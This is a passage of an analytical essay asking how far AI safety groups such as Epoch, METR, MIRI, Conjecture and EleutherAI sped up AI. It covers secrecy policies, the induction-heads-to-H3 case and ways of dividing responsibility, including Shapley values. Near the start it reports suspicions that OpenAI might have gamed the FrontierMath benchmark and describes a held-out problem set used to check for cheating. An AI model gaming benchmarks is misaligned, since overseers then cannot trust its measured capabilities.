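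Epoch soon added that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them, and that Epoch was preparing a separate set of 50 whose solutions OpenAI would not see, to check for cheating. When Epoch tested the public version of o3 that April, the model scored about 10%. This didn't prove that OpenAI had cheated, because the December result came from an earlier version of the model that used more computing power, and Epoch had also changed the set of problems.

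OpenAI promised verbally not to train on the problems but remained free to use them in other ways. A few hundred problems are too few to teach a model much mathematics, but researchers can use them to find out which of several training methods works best. This is a capability spillover, because a difficult test with fresh problems and reliable answers is valuable to anyone developing a model. The spillover was probably small, because OpenAI could have hired mathematicians directly, although gathering so many would have taken longer and some might have refused.

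OpenAI also got an impressive score to announce at o3's launch, on a test that most people took to be independent. The harm to Epoch's credibility is easier to establish than any acceleration. Epoch had accepted OpenAI's money, given it privileged access, and agreed to keep quiet about the arrangement. Epoch's leaders made those choices, so FrontierMath belongs in Epoch's record regardless of what its staff did later.

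### Mechanize and the question of former staff

In April 2025, Besiroglu left Epoch with his colleagues Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett to found Mechanize. The company's stated aim is to fully automate the economy. It builds simulated work environments where AI agents can practice, and sells them to AI developers. In September 2025, TechCrunch reported that Anthropic was working with Mechanize.

Critics took this as proof of what they had feared about Epoch. Habryka said it roughly confirmed that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capability work. Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, wrote in a forum comment that he somewhat favored faster AI development, partly so that his family and friends could benefit from it. He would accept some extra risk for that, though he was nervous about this view. His comment won't have reassured people who had supported Epoch because they wanted AI to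 slow down. It also suggests that some of them had misjudged Epoch. Many of its staff cared about AI risk, but its work was to study AI progress, and it never promised to slow that progress.

Mechanize should count in Epoch's record only to the extent that Epoch made the company more likely to exist or more effective. Erdil and Barnett, both former Epoch employees, would probably have believed in automation wherever they worked, and other companies were already selling practice environments to the labs.

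Epoch seems to have helped Mechanize to some degree. Mechanize's founders studied the economics of automation at Epoch, largely with money from donors worried about AI risk, and argued for broad automation in its newsletter. FrontierMath gave Epoch experience in paying experts to write hard problems with checkable answers, which is close to what Mechanize sells. The reputations the founders built at Epoch, a respected nonprofit, probably also helped them find investors and staff.

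Epoch would bear more responsibility for Mechanize if it had invested in the company or let staff build it during working hours, but there is no public sign of either. It would bear less if the founders had left years earlier or gone into unrelated work. Epoch's fair share of Mechanize's effect might therefore be above zero but well under half, and that effect is small so far if competitors could have supplied the same environments.

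Critics who hold an organization responsible for what its members do later have to apply that rule to good outcomes as well as bad ones. Michaël Trazzi counted it in EleutherAI's favor that several core members went into alignment work. By the same reasoning, Mechanize counts against Epoch, because former Epoch staff founded it. If people are responsible for their own careers, neither outcome should count in the organization's record.

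### What governments and the public gained

*Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* questions whether the public learned much from METR's graph, since so many people use AI every day and can see what it does. But using a chatbot shows what it can do now, not how fast that is changing. A programmer in March 2025 could see that models failed at long tasks, but couldn't easily have worked out that the length of task they could complete had doubled about every seven months for six years.

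Forecasters used the graph to test their beliefs. Greenblatt had thought horizons might reach eight hours by summer 2025 if progress was very fast. When GPT-5's horizon turned out to be a little over two hours, he concluded that progress was somewhat faster than before, but without a large jump. Cotra made the opposite correction. In January 2026 she predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. Less than two months later, the 12-hour estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 convinced her she had been much too conservative.

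METR also used the trend in its own risk assessments. After studying GPT-5.1, it extrapolated the trend aggressively and concluded that another six months of development would pose little risk of the kinds it had examined. A company or government could act on that conclusion, and later measurements could prove it wrong.

Government use of such measurements is easiest to see in Britain, where UK AISI reported in December 2025 that the length of cybersecurity tasks that models could complete was doubling roughly every eight months. This gave officials a measurement like METR's for a danger they were already responsible for. In the United States, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, cited METR's graph when it argued for stronger safeguards. Laws that exist because of the graph are harder to find.

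The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Companies rarely publish how many operations they used, so Epoch's estimates help outsiders see which models probably exceed the threshold.

METR's November 2026 study of Anthropic combined measurements from both organizations. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR found capabilities advancing at about twice their earlier rate, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Part of the evidence was Anthropic's progress on Epoch's capabilities index since October 2025. Outsiders could check that part of the argument because the index was public, whereas Anthropic had METR redact some of the other evidence.

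## Research withheld to avoid helping AI developers

METR and Epoch publish their measurements knowing that AI companies and investors will read them. Some other safety organizations have kept findings to themselves for fear of speeding up AI, which has left them with fewer papers, fewer recruits and a weaker reputation. Their record is harder to judge because outsiders can't examine unpublished work.

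### MIRI's nondisclosure policy

In November 2018 MIRI announced that it would keep most of its research private. In *2018 update: our new research directions*, Nate Soares (2018) called the policy "nondisclosed-by-default". Results would stay inside MIRI unless someone decided to release them, usually because they expected a particular safety benefit.

MIRI had recently begun looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the procedure that trains neural networks by adjusting them a little at a time. It wanted methods that people could understand and aim at a chosen goal from the start. Soares worried that this work could help AI developers, even though he admitted that the methods would not be sorting cat pictures anytime soon.

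Soares explained the worry with two comparisons. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound. This shows how large the errors might be but doesn't make computers any faster. If MIRI's discoveries were like that, he thought MIRI should spread them as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat by itself, but it was central to how people discovered machine learning. Soares thought MIRI's work might turn out to be like either one, and that nobody could tell which until years later.

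He also thought the fear of spillovers was making MIRI's researchers worse at their jobs. Several of them, including Soares, had noticed themselves avoiding ideas whose consequences they hadn't yet thought through. They reported thinking more freely at closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside the group. Under the new policy, they could tell colleagues about an idea before working out whether it was safe to publish. The only evidence for this benefit is the researchers' own accounts.

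Withholding research was only partly a sacrifice for safety, because MIRI had other reasons not to publish. Writing for outsiders took time, few outsiders cared about the questions MIRI was asking, and the staff saw little value in the work of writing. Soares compared MIRI's research to the notebooks of Michael Faraday, which other physicists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned the ideas into equations.

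Soares expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. MIRI would find it harder to attract and assess researchers, get useful criticism and persuade donors. It would also help outside researchers less and have the trouble of keeping secrets. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) reported that recruitment was going increasingly well, which suggested that the fear about hiring was exaggerated. But the three new research staff it listed had joined since MIRI's 2017 fundraiser, a period that began well before the policy.

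In December 2020 MIRI reported limited progress on its new research directions and said it was reconsidering its strategy. It doesn't seem to have announced a formal end to its policy of withholding research, although the policy mattered less as the work it covered wound down. In 2018 Soares had said that MIRI should leave outreach to others, but by the time of the *MIRI 2024 mission and strategy update*, policy work and outreach had become its main focus. One reader welcomed the change but wondered whether staff probably hired for their technical skill could make the switch.

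The policy probably prevented very little acceleration. Soares had written that leaks would matter less if existing deep learning was already close to producing AGI, and the strongest models of 2026 still come from scaled-up neural networks trained by gradient descent. But people at MIRI disagreed about how soon AGI would come, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if it came soon. The secrecy did lasting harm, though. MIRI has published little about what it tried, so a researcher with similar ideas today could spend years repeating work that already failed.

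### Conjecture's rules and EleutherAI's unnamed findings

Conjecture, Connor Leahy's alignment company, wrote more detailed rules in its *Internal Infohazard Policy* (2022). The policy covers information hazards, meaning information that does harm by spreading, but only those that might bring AGI closer. Its examples range from code that trains neural networks faster to revealing Conjecture's interest in a training technique that somebody else has already published, which could draw attention to the technique.

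Conjecture classifies every project as secret, private or public. It keeps a written list of the people who know about each secret project. Private information can go to looser groups, such as the staff of another safety organization. Any project that could conceivably advance capabilities should start as secret. Leahy, as coordinator, knows about every project, and anyone who leaks on purpose loses their job. A private project can become public only if every member and a strong majority of trusted outsiders agree. Conjecture was considering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano as trusted outsiders.

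Conjecture justified the lists by reasoning that if each person independently keeps all the company's secrets with probability p, the chance that 30 people all do so is p³⁰.

| Chance that each person keeps every secret | Chance that all 30 do |
|---|---|
| 99% | 74% |
| 95% | 21% |
| 90% | 4% |

Conjecture's rules set out who makes decisions about secrets and who may know them, but give little help in telling a dangerous idea from a harmless one. Publishing the rules showed other organizations how Conjecture would treat shared secrets, and critics could hold it to that promise. But nobody could tell from the published rules whether they had stopped a harmful leak.

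EleutherAI's restraint is even harder to assess. Leahy says the group, despite its reputation for openness, never had a policy of releasing everything, and that it delayed or withheld a number of discoveries because they might have sped up AI. He hasn't said publicly what they were. Without at least a topic and a date, nobody can tell whether another group soon found the same thing.

### From induction heads to Hungry Hungry Hippos

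The usual argument for withholding research is that understanding AI systems helps people build better ones. One case lets us test this argument, because the people who used the safety research explained what they took from it.

In 2022 Anthropic researchers published a study of what they called induction heads. These are attention heads, small transformer components that draw information from earlier words, and they use that information to continue patterns. Suppose a story mentions Priya Raman on its first page. When "Priya" appears again, an induction head makes "Raman" more likely to come next. A head in an earlier layer has already labeled each word with the word before it, so "Raman" carries the label "Priya". The induction head matches the current word to that label and copies the word carrying it. The researchers argued that this mechanism explains most of a transformer's ability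 to learn from examples in its prompt.

Attention in a transformer compares each word with all the earlier ones, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the computation. State-space models instead keep a running summary of the text, and their computation grows only slightly faster than the text's length. In 2022 they were still worse than transformers at language. *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (Fu, Dao et al., 2022) used Anthropic's findings to investigate why.

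Fu and colleagues gave small models two tests. In the induction test, a model had to recall which symbol had followed a special marker earlier in a sequence. In the associative recall test, which came from older work, it had to recall which symbol was paired with the last one it read. After reading "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1 a", for example, it should answer 2. Transformers solved both tests, but the existing state-space models failed the first badly and often made mistakes on the second. Fu and colleagues concluded that these models were bad at remembering what had followed a particular event and at comparing symbols far apart.

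They designed a new layer, called H3, to do both. In its simplest form, it computes:

output = Q × long memory(short memory(K) × V)

The model learns to produce three versions of the input, called Q, K and V. In the example above, the short memory still holds "a" when the 2 arrives, so the first multiplication lets the 2 through. The long memory then stores the 2 for the rest of the sequence. When "a" appears again, the second multiplication lets the stored 2 out.

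| Model | Induction test | Associative recall | Perplexity on web text |
|---|---|---|---|
| S4D (state-space) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 |
| Gated State Spaces with two attention layers | – | – | 19.8 |
| H3 with two attention layers | – | – | 19.6 |

Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts real text, so lower is better. H3 closed almost nine-tenths of the perplexity gap between the transformer and the better of the two older state-space models. A version with two attention layers added beat the transformer. The team then trained versions with up to 2.7 billion parameters on EleutherAI's Pile, and these generated text 2.4 times as fast as transformers.

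Safety research therefore did contribute to H3, but it was only one of the sources. Anthropic's work supplied a test and helped show what was missing. The multiplications came from linear attention, a form of attention that needs less compute and that other researchers had already developed. The results for the mixed models also weaken the case for H3's special design. Gated State Spaces had done terribly on the induction test, yet with two attention layers it came within 0.2 points of the H3 version. So most of the advantage over a transformer came from mixing the two kinds of layer, which a team could have tried without knowing about induction heads.

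### Did the architecture matter to leading models?

*Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about H3, reported that a follow-up design called Hyena also drew on interpretability research. Hyena's creators thanked the "inspiring research on mechanistic understanding of Transformers". The post's author doubted that either design would make advanced AI arrive much sooner, but afterward took the risks of publishing interpretability research more seriously. An interpretability researcher replied that other papers had also credited such research for improvements, but that as far as he knew, none of those improvements had held up in larger models.

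That reply now looks a little too strong. In December 2023, Albert Gu and H3 co-designer Tri Dao introduced Mamba, a state-space model that built on H3. They also tested it on an induction task. AI21 Labs, Nvidia and IBM have since released models that combine Mamba layers with attention. These models are useful, particularly for long texts, but they are not among the most capable.

There is no public sign that the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google use a design descended from H3. The companies no longer publish their architectures in detail, so outsiders can't rule it out. Dao and several of the same colleagues had a much clearer effect on the industry with FlashAttention, a faster way to run ordinary attention on graphics chips, and that work did not draw on interpretability research.

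People disagree about whether interpretability research has led to major improvements in AI partly because they define interpretability differently. In a discussion of *A rocket interpretability analogy*, a commenter said that nobody had yet used interpretability to make a major improvement that wouldn't have happened otherwise, and warned against judging a technique by the paper that introduces it. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, an essay on a Stanford website, uses a broader definition and credits studies of attention with several fundamental improvements. One example is the attention sink, a model's tendency to direct spare attention to the first few words of a text. OpenAI's 2025 gpt-oss models have a component that addresses this problem. But the best-known research on attention sinks came from academics and Meta researchers trying to make models handle long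 texts, so this example is weak evidence against safety organizations.

The H3 case suggests that Anthropic's publication caused a small spillover. If Anthropic had kept its work on induction heads private, Fu and colleagues would still have had the associative-recall test, which exposed a similar weakness. In the discussion of his essay, Richard Ngo, a harsh critic of other safety work, named the induction-heads research as some of the interpretability work he admires.

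### Credit for ideas that nobody published

In his reply to Ngo, Jan Kulveit complains about steps not taken. He is referring to ideas that his Prague research group, ACS, discussed at its early 2023 retreat, namely scratchpads for language models and software to make the models better agents. Nobody outside the group can confirm what its members said there, but the dates of other people's work show how much difference keeping the ideas private could have made.

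Google researchers published a paper on scratchpads in November 2021. In January 2022, another Google team described chain-of-thought prompting, getting a model to write out its reasoning before it answers. A method for combining this reasoning with actions, such as searching Wikipedia, followed that October. By March 2023, the free program Auto-GPT let anyone run GPT-4 as a crude agent. ACS may have had better versions of these ideas, but the basic versions were already public. Its members may have given up attention and money without preventing much harm.

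Kulveit later added that ACS's funding problems lasted from 2023 to 2025, and that it has since had more funding and grown quickly. It is hard to know how much of the problem came from withholding research, because a group working on abstract theory might have struggled to raise money anyway.

The claim about Janus, a pseudonymous researcher known for studying how language models behave, is also secondhand. In *What just happened?*, Ngo writes that Janus knew about chain-of-thought prompting more than a year before it became mainstream, and that as he understands it, she avoided publicizing it widely for fear of speeding up AI. He gives no document or date. It is plausible that she knew that early, because players of AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on GPT-3, were already posting in the summer of 2020 that the model did better at arithmetic when it worked step by step. Because those posts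 were public, her silence could not have kept the idea secret. It might have delayed when people took the idea seriously, but any estimate of the delay is a guess.

Ngo originally contrasted Janus and MIRI with Dario Amodei, who he said had been unwilling to hold back even OpenAI's 2020 paper on scaling laws. He has since withdrawn that claim because of new evidence. Ngo had worked at OpenAI, though he joined after Amodei left, and his withdrawal of the claim shows that even a well-connected researcher can misjudge who showed restraint.

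Kulveit also argued that people in the field pay more attention to those who joined a frontier lab and left in protest than to those who never joined. His example was Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and became one of its best-known critics. A more farsighted Kokotajlo would have turned the job down, and few people would have heard of him. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders usually can't distinguish someone who refused to work at a lab from someone who couldn't get hired. Oliver Habryka replied that in his own circle, having worked at a lab badly hurts a person's reputation, while Scott Garrabrant, a theorist known for his work at MIRI, is highly respected. So people who stay away do get some credit, at least from those who know them well.

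One participant suggested penalizing harmful acts instead of rewarding restraint, since "anyone can claim to have not done stuff." The advantage is that a released model or published technique leaves evidence. But a group like ACS would still have nothing to show donors.

### Publishing fingerprints of withheld ideas

Another reply to Ngo proposed that researchers make their restraint checkable by publishing a cryptographic hash of each idea they withheld, then revealing the idea once somebody else had found it. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a document. Nobody can reconstruct the document from the hash, and changing a single letter of the document produces a completely different hash. If ACS had posted a hash of its notes in early 2023, it could release the original notes today, and anyone could confirm that they had not changed since.

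One researcher said he had considered doing this with his own ideas but decided against it. To prove he'd had a good version of an idea, he would have to write it up carefully and perhaps run experiments, which was too much work for something he didn't intend to pursue. Another commenter thought that having an idea is a small part of the difficulty of improving AI. A vague note that models should think before they answer would earn little credit, because making that work took years of engineering.

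Cheating would also be easy. Someone could post 200 fingerprints of guesses and reveal only the lucky ones. If each guess had a 2% chance of coming true, the chance of at least one success would be:

1 − 0.98²⁰⁰ ≈ 98%

Researchers could prevent this by numbering their entries and promising to reveal all of them, including the failures, by a fixed date. But they might then have to publish an idea while it was still dangerous. They would also need to add a long random string to each document before hashing it, because otherwise an outsider could hash likely sentences until one matched.

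Even a perfect fingerprinting system would prove only that a document existed on a certain day, not that the idea was original, that it would have worked, or that its owner had kept it from friends at OpenAI. It might also encourage safety researchers to spend more time thinking of ways to make AI more capable, because those ideas would earn credit. Fingerprints could still help with claims like the one about Janus, where part of the dispute is who knew what and when.

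### The case against secrecy

Sam Marks of Anthropic, who defended the work on RLHF, thinks fear of spillovers produces bad science. In his reply to Ngo, he argued that the line between capabilities and alignment doesn't match any real division in the subject, so studying either one raises questions about the other. In his view, researchers who avoid the capability questions will misunderstand their own results, and those who study them in secret lose the outside scrutiny that science needs. Marks also doubts that people can recognize progress by argument alone. He thinks practical tests help separate real insights from illusions, and that without them researchers can easily fall for a fad.

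Outsiders could not test the methods of MIRI's secret program and could judge it only by the researchers' own excitement. Soares would reply that most readers had misunderstood MIRI's published papers, so secrecy lost him little useful criticism. That may have been true of the average reader, but one good critic might have saved MIRI a year of work.

Marks acknowledges that he publishes less than he used to, partly because some of his work involves Anthropic's private training methods or makes its models more valuable, and he would have to fight colleagues to release it. Anthropic can still build a technique it withholds into Claude, whereas no AI developer could use one that MIRI withheld. Anthropic's secrecy therefore slows its competitors without necessarily slowing AI.

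Ngo answered that he doesn't want to forbid any questions. He objects to research done mainly to find out whether a method works, and prefers research meant to explain something surprising. That puts him closer to Marks than his essay suggests, but it doesn't help much in deciding what to publish.

Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan wrote *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023) partly because H3 had alarmed people in the field. They recommended showing risky work to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. They warned that a few decisions would probably account for most of the harm or benefit, so a researcher who has safely published five minor results has learned little about whether to publish a major one. They also suspected that interpretability had done little for capabilities because it wasn't yet good enough to be useful for anything, including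 safety.

The people they consulted disagreed sharply. Soares wanted a large community whose members shared findings freely with each other but not with outsiders. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, thought barriers to sharing would stop the field from growing, and that newcomers worried far too much about spillovers from their first projects. He and Stephen Casper, another safety researcher, suggested that if a project would be too dangerous to publish, it is usually better to work on something else.

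A commenter on *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* quoted another argument for openness, which treats interpretability as a set of tools rather than a single great discovery. Tools improve when thousands of people use them, complain and fix small faults, as happened with the free software that most AI researchers use. On this view, speeding up AI by six months over five years would be worth it if everyone could then look inside their models fairly easily. The six months is an illustration rather than an estimate, and the trade is good only if people use what they see to make the models safer.

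The most practical objection to Soares's closed community is that nobody has worked out how to run one across several organizations. When a reader asked how it would work, one supporter admitted that he mostly meant keeping findings within a single research group and had no good answer for independent researchers. He imagined a private version of a site like LessWrong, where authors would choose their readers, who would sign a promise not to use the work to make AI more capable, but he said he couldn't really picture it working.

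## How much of a harm can be attributed to one organization

If another group would publish a dangerous idea a month later, withholding it achieves little and publishing it may do little damage. Most defenses in these disputes therefore include some version of "someone else would have done it". People who make this argument rarely explain how they divide responsibility between those who acted and those who would have. Different ways of dividing it can assign the same organization all, part or none of the blame for a harm.

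### Counterfactual impact

The simplest method compares the actual world with a world that lacks one party:

counterfactual impact = value of what happened − value of what would have happened without that party

Counterfactual attribution works well when one party acts and everyone else stays the same, but it goes wrong when several parties contribute. Sempere (2019), in *Shapley values*, gives the example of Alice and Bob, who each donate $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and produces 15 units of good. The project would fail if either donor withdrew, so each has an impact of 15 units, and together they can claim 30 units from a project that produced 15. Likewise, if a harmful lab needed both its investor and its chief scientist, each is responsible for all of the harm by this measure.

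Double counting can also lead people to choose badly. Suppose Alice and Bob could each produce 10 units of impact alone, or fund a joint project that produces 15. If each counts all 15 units as their own impact, they fund the joint project, and the world gets 15 units instead of 20.

The method makes the opposite mistake when either party could have produced the result alone. Newton and Leibniz each invented calculus, so by this measure neither made a difference. Sempere also imagines ten people who each publish a copy of GPT-2, where the first copy does 10 million units of damage and the rest do none. If any one of them had held back, the other nine would still have published, so the method attributes none of the damage to anyone. EleutherAI and Meta came close to this situation in 2021 and 2022, when they published similar open models within months of each other.

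### The Shapley value

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method that avoids both mistakes. If the parties joined a project one at a time, each could be credited with whatever changed when it joined. A party's Shapley value is the average of that credit over every order in which the parties could have joined.

Suppose some founders can start a lab only if an investor takes part and at least one of two acquaintances, Ana and Ben, introduces them. The investor, Ana and Ben can join in six orders.

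| Order of joining | Who makes the lab possible |
|---|---|
| Investor, Ana, Ben | Ana |
| Investor, Ben, Ana | Ben |
| Ana, investor, Ben | Investor |
| Ben, investor, Ana | Investor |
| Ana, Ben, investor | Investor |
| Ben, Ana, investor | Investor |

The investor makes the difference in four of the six orders and so gets 2/3 of the responsibility, while Ana and Ben get 1/6 each. Counterfactual impact would give the investor all of the responsibility and Ana and Ben none, because the lab needed only one of the two. Shapley shares always add up to the total, so in the GPT-2 example each of the ten people is responsible for 1 million units of damage.

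If there are n possible introducers, the investor makes the difference in every order except those where the investor joins first, so the investor's share is n/(n + 1). Sempere applies the same arithmetic to an organization that has several qualified applicants for one job. He guesses that the organization's share is (n − 1)/n, but his own results for one, two and three applicants fit n/(n + 1) instead. By the correct formula, a safety researcher who takes a job at a frontier lab that six other people could have done equally well is responsible for 1/56, or about 2%, of what the job produces. The counterfactual method would give 0%.

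The Shapley value is appealing partly because it is the only formula that satisfies a few reasonable rules. The shares must add up to the total, interchangeable parties must get equal shares, and a party that never changes the outcome must get nothing. A party's shares of two separate outcomes must also add up to its share of both together. The essay *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals* calls it "indisputably correct" for situations where people cooperate.

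### Objections to the Shapley value

Maximizing Shapley value can mislead someone deciding what to do next. Suppose Bob has already paid his $1,000 and can't get it back. Alice can complete the joint project, which adds 15 units, or produce 10 units alone. She should clearly complete the project, but her Shapley share of it is only 7.5, so a person who maximized Shapley value would work alone. This is a counterexample to Sempere's informal proof that people who each maximize their Shapley value per dollar will together get the best total.

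A funder who ranks projects by Shapley share could choose the wrong one. If a project is worth 3 units and another donor will almost certainly pay for it, the funder's share is still 1.5. That ranks it above a neglected project worth 1 unit, even though the neglected project is the only one where the funder's money is likely to change the outcome.

The shares also depend on who counts as a party. If the founders count as a fourth party that the lab can't do without, Ana's share falls from 1/6 to 1/12 and the investor's from 2/3 to 5/12, although nobody has behaved differently. Sempere finds the same effect in an example where a government vaccinates 3 million people and a charity's reminders bring in 500,000 more. The charity's share is 250,000 vaccinations if the government is counted as one party, and about 45,000 if it is counted as ten agencies that all have to cooperate. A critic could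 therefore enlarge Open Philanthropy's share of OpenAI's founding years by treating everyone else involved as a single party, and a defender could shrink it by listing them separately.

The method requires a value for every possible combination of parties, and ten parties have 1,024 combinations. Historians can make a reasonable guess about OpenAI without Elon Musk, but they can say almost nothing about OpenAI with Microsoft and without Musk, Ilya Sutskever and DeepMind.

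Ben's 1/6 share is also open to a moral objection, because he gets it whether he introduced the founders to the investor or only would have done so if Ana hadn't. That makes sense for a measure of influence, but few people would blame Ben for a lab he had nothing to do with. The Shapley value is more useful for dividing credit or blame afterward among people who did act than for choosing between actions, which requires the counterfactual.

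### Acts that only make something happen sooner

Ana's counterfactual impact is zero only because the example treats the lab's founding as something that either happens or doesn't. Suppose instead that Ana makes the introduction in 2010 and Ben would have made it in 2012. Without the investor, or without any introduction, the founders would have found other money in 2014. The outcome is now how many years before 2014 the lab starts.

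| Party | Counterfactual impact | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| Investor | 4 years | 2 years 4 months |
| Ana | 2 years | 1 year 4 months |
| Ben | 0 | 4 months |
| Sum | 6 years | 4 years |

Ana is replaceable, but without her the lab would still have started two years later. The counterfactual figures add up to six years, although the lab started only four years early, so adding them double-counts again. The estimate that Peter Thiel's money let DeepMind start up to two or three years sooner is also a counterfactual figure, so it would be wrong to add it to a separate figure for whoever introduced him to the founders.

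A full counterfactual also includes what those who would otherwise have done the work did instead. In one of Sempere's examples, a charity spends $1 million on bed nets. If it hadn't, a government department would have spent $500,000 on them. The department instead spends that money on something half as valuable, so the charity's impact is $750,000, which is more than the $500,000 of extra nets. Likewise, a safety researcher who develops a technique before a company's own engineers do may free those engineers to work on another one. The harm from the technique is small if the engineers would soon have found it anyway, but the researcher has also saved the company some engineering time.

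### From one company to the whole field

Two years gained at one lab are worth much less than two years of progress in AI as a whole, because the lab may be behind its rivals or run short of chips. One of the few explicit attempts to convert one company's time into the field's time concerns a delay at Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model, the initial stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text and other data, by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei as calling the delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

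The AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, estimated that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*). A company can still lose much of its lead from a six-week delay that hardly changes when the technology arrives.

The estimate assumes that only pretraining stops and Anthropic's other research continues, so the company can start the delayed run with better methods than it would have had in November. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the delay. The result also depends on how close AI is to automating AI research. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect that unless companies deliberately slow down, AI will probably become good enough in 2027 for a company to prefer it to its entire human research staff. If that forecast is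 wrong, the estimate of two to three days may be wrong too. The six-week figure is also uncertain. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the time on later stages of training anyway, in which case the real delay was shorter.

Two to three days is 5–7% of six weeks. If the same ratio applied to speedups, an organization that helped one leading lab start a training run four weeks early would bring dangerous capabilities forward by one to two days. This estimate is probably too low for a published technique, which every lab can use at once, and may be too high for a technique that helps only a lab well behind the leaders.

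The ratio is very different when a delay repeats. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on more capable AI. Lifland expects that if it kept doing this while AI increasingly sped up its own development, AI research would be automated about two weeks later and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the project's latest model of that period and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Their title presents even 126 days as a short delay, because researchers can carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. But a 14-day wait with every model still causes a far longer delay than a single six-week stop. By the same logic, a safety organization that makes all later research slightly faster could do more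 harm than one that helps a company finish a single model early.

Rivals' reactions can make the effect larger or smaller. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distill (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* (UChicago News) describes an economic model in which competitors slow down when a company credibly commits to caution. A leader that speeds up can also make its rivals speed up, and Amodei admits that being ahead "also accelerates the field". ChatGPT's launch probably mattered mostly through such reactions, so its estimated effect of a few weeks to about four months is far larger than the effect of starting one training run early.

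### Applying the same discount to benefits

An organization that discounts a harm because someone else would have caused it has to apply the same reasoning to its benefits, though the discounts can differ in size. Companies compete to build products, so several groups may be only a few months behind the inventor of a commercially useful technique, while nobody may be close to running a safety study that makes no money. If an organization released a model six months before a rival and ran a study five years before anyone else would have, it can fairly discount the harm more than the benefit, but it needs evidence for both estimates.

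The rule also covers how far down a chain of events to count. A critic who blames the early warnings about AI for DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic should also credit those warnings for leading researchers, donors and officials to take the danger seriously. The credit might be larger than the blame or much smaller, but a critic who counts bad consequences over 15 years should count the good ones over the same period.

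Amodei says Anthropic set out to make AI less risky overall than it would be if the company didn't exist, partly through what he calls a "Race to the Top". Anthropic tells new hires to let the companies they turned down know which responsible practice attracted them, and he says those companies then become much more interested in that practice. If Anthropic takes credit for practices that rivals adopt to keep up with it, it must also accept blame for their working faster to keep up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, makes a similar point and considers this a poor trade because he thinks even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate.

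The excuse that someone else would have done it anyway is weakest when several groups use it about each other. In *What just happened?*, Richard Ngo says he doesn't remember well how the ChatGPT team justified the launch, but expects that they thought someone else would do it if they didn't. The most likely candidates were other researchers who said they cared about alignment and were justifying their own work in the same way. Each team could have been right about the others, as in Sempere's example of the ten copies of GPT-2, while all of them together made the launch happen sooner. Ngo calls this a "colossal coordination failure". One remedy is to treat groups that could have coordinated as a single party and ask what would have happened if all of them had held back. Whether these teams could have coordinated is debatable, because they worked for competing companies, but many of their members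 knew each other and some had been colleagues.

Ngo calls a related habit a "bottleneck of the gaps". People defend speeding up one input to AI, such as algorithms or investment, by assuming that some other input is what limits progress. His examples include safety advocates who have worked on getting American visas for AI researchers or have considered starting a Europe-wide AI project. Any one of them might be right about this, but they can't all be right if advocates are speeding up every input.

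### What people could have foreseen

A fair judgment of an organization's conduct depends on the odds at the time of its decision, not on the outcome. Suppose a release had a 10% chance of bringing advanced AI forward by six months and a 90% chance of changing nothing. The expected acceleration was about 18 days, and the decision was equally good or bad whether or not the six months were lost.

Negligence law similarly makes people pay for harm, usually only if they were careless and could have foreseen that kind of harm. Amodei wants AI companies to remain liable on these terms, with responsibility divided by fault, and Mowshowitz quotes him and agrees. Dividing by fault can give very different results from the Shapley value. The investor in the example has a share of 2/3 but might owe nothing after making careful inquiries, while Ana could owe a great deal if she knew the founders were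 reckless.

If Eliezer Yudkowsky introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel in 2010, he could have foreseen the general kind of harm, because they wanted to build AGI and he already believed that AGI could kill everyone. He could hardly have foreseen that Elon Musk would meet Demis Hassabis through Thiel's circle and later help start OpenAI as a rival lab. OpenAI may therefore belong among the introduction's effects, but it shouldn't count for much in a judgment of Yudkowsky's conduct.

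Critics writing in 2026 know how ChatGPT turned out, which makes its success look more predictable than it was. Objections from before the launch are better evidence of what people could foresee. Ngo found few public discussions from before ChatGPT about whether the alignment community should criticize AI companies. The notable ones included an early objection to OpenAI by the blogger Scott Alexander. Ngo also discovered that he had strongly downvoted another critical post when it came out, which he thinks he did for fear of alienating OpenAI. So at least some people had raised the worry, and the shortage of debate is poor evidence that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

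### The unilateralist's curse

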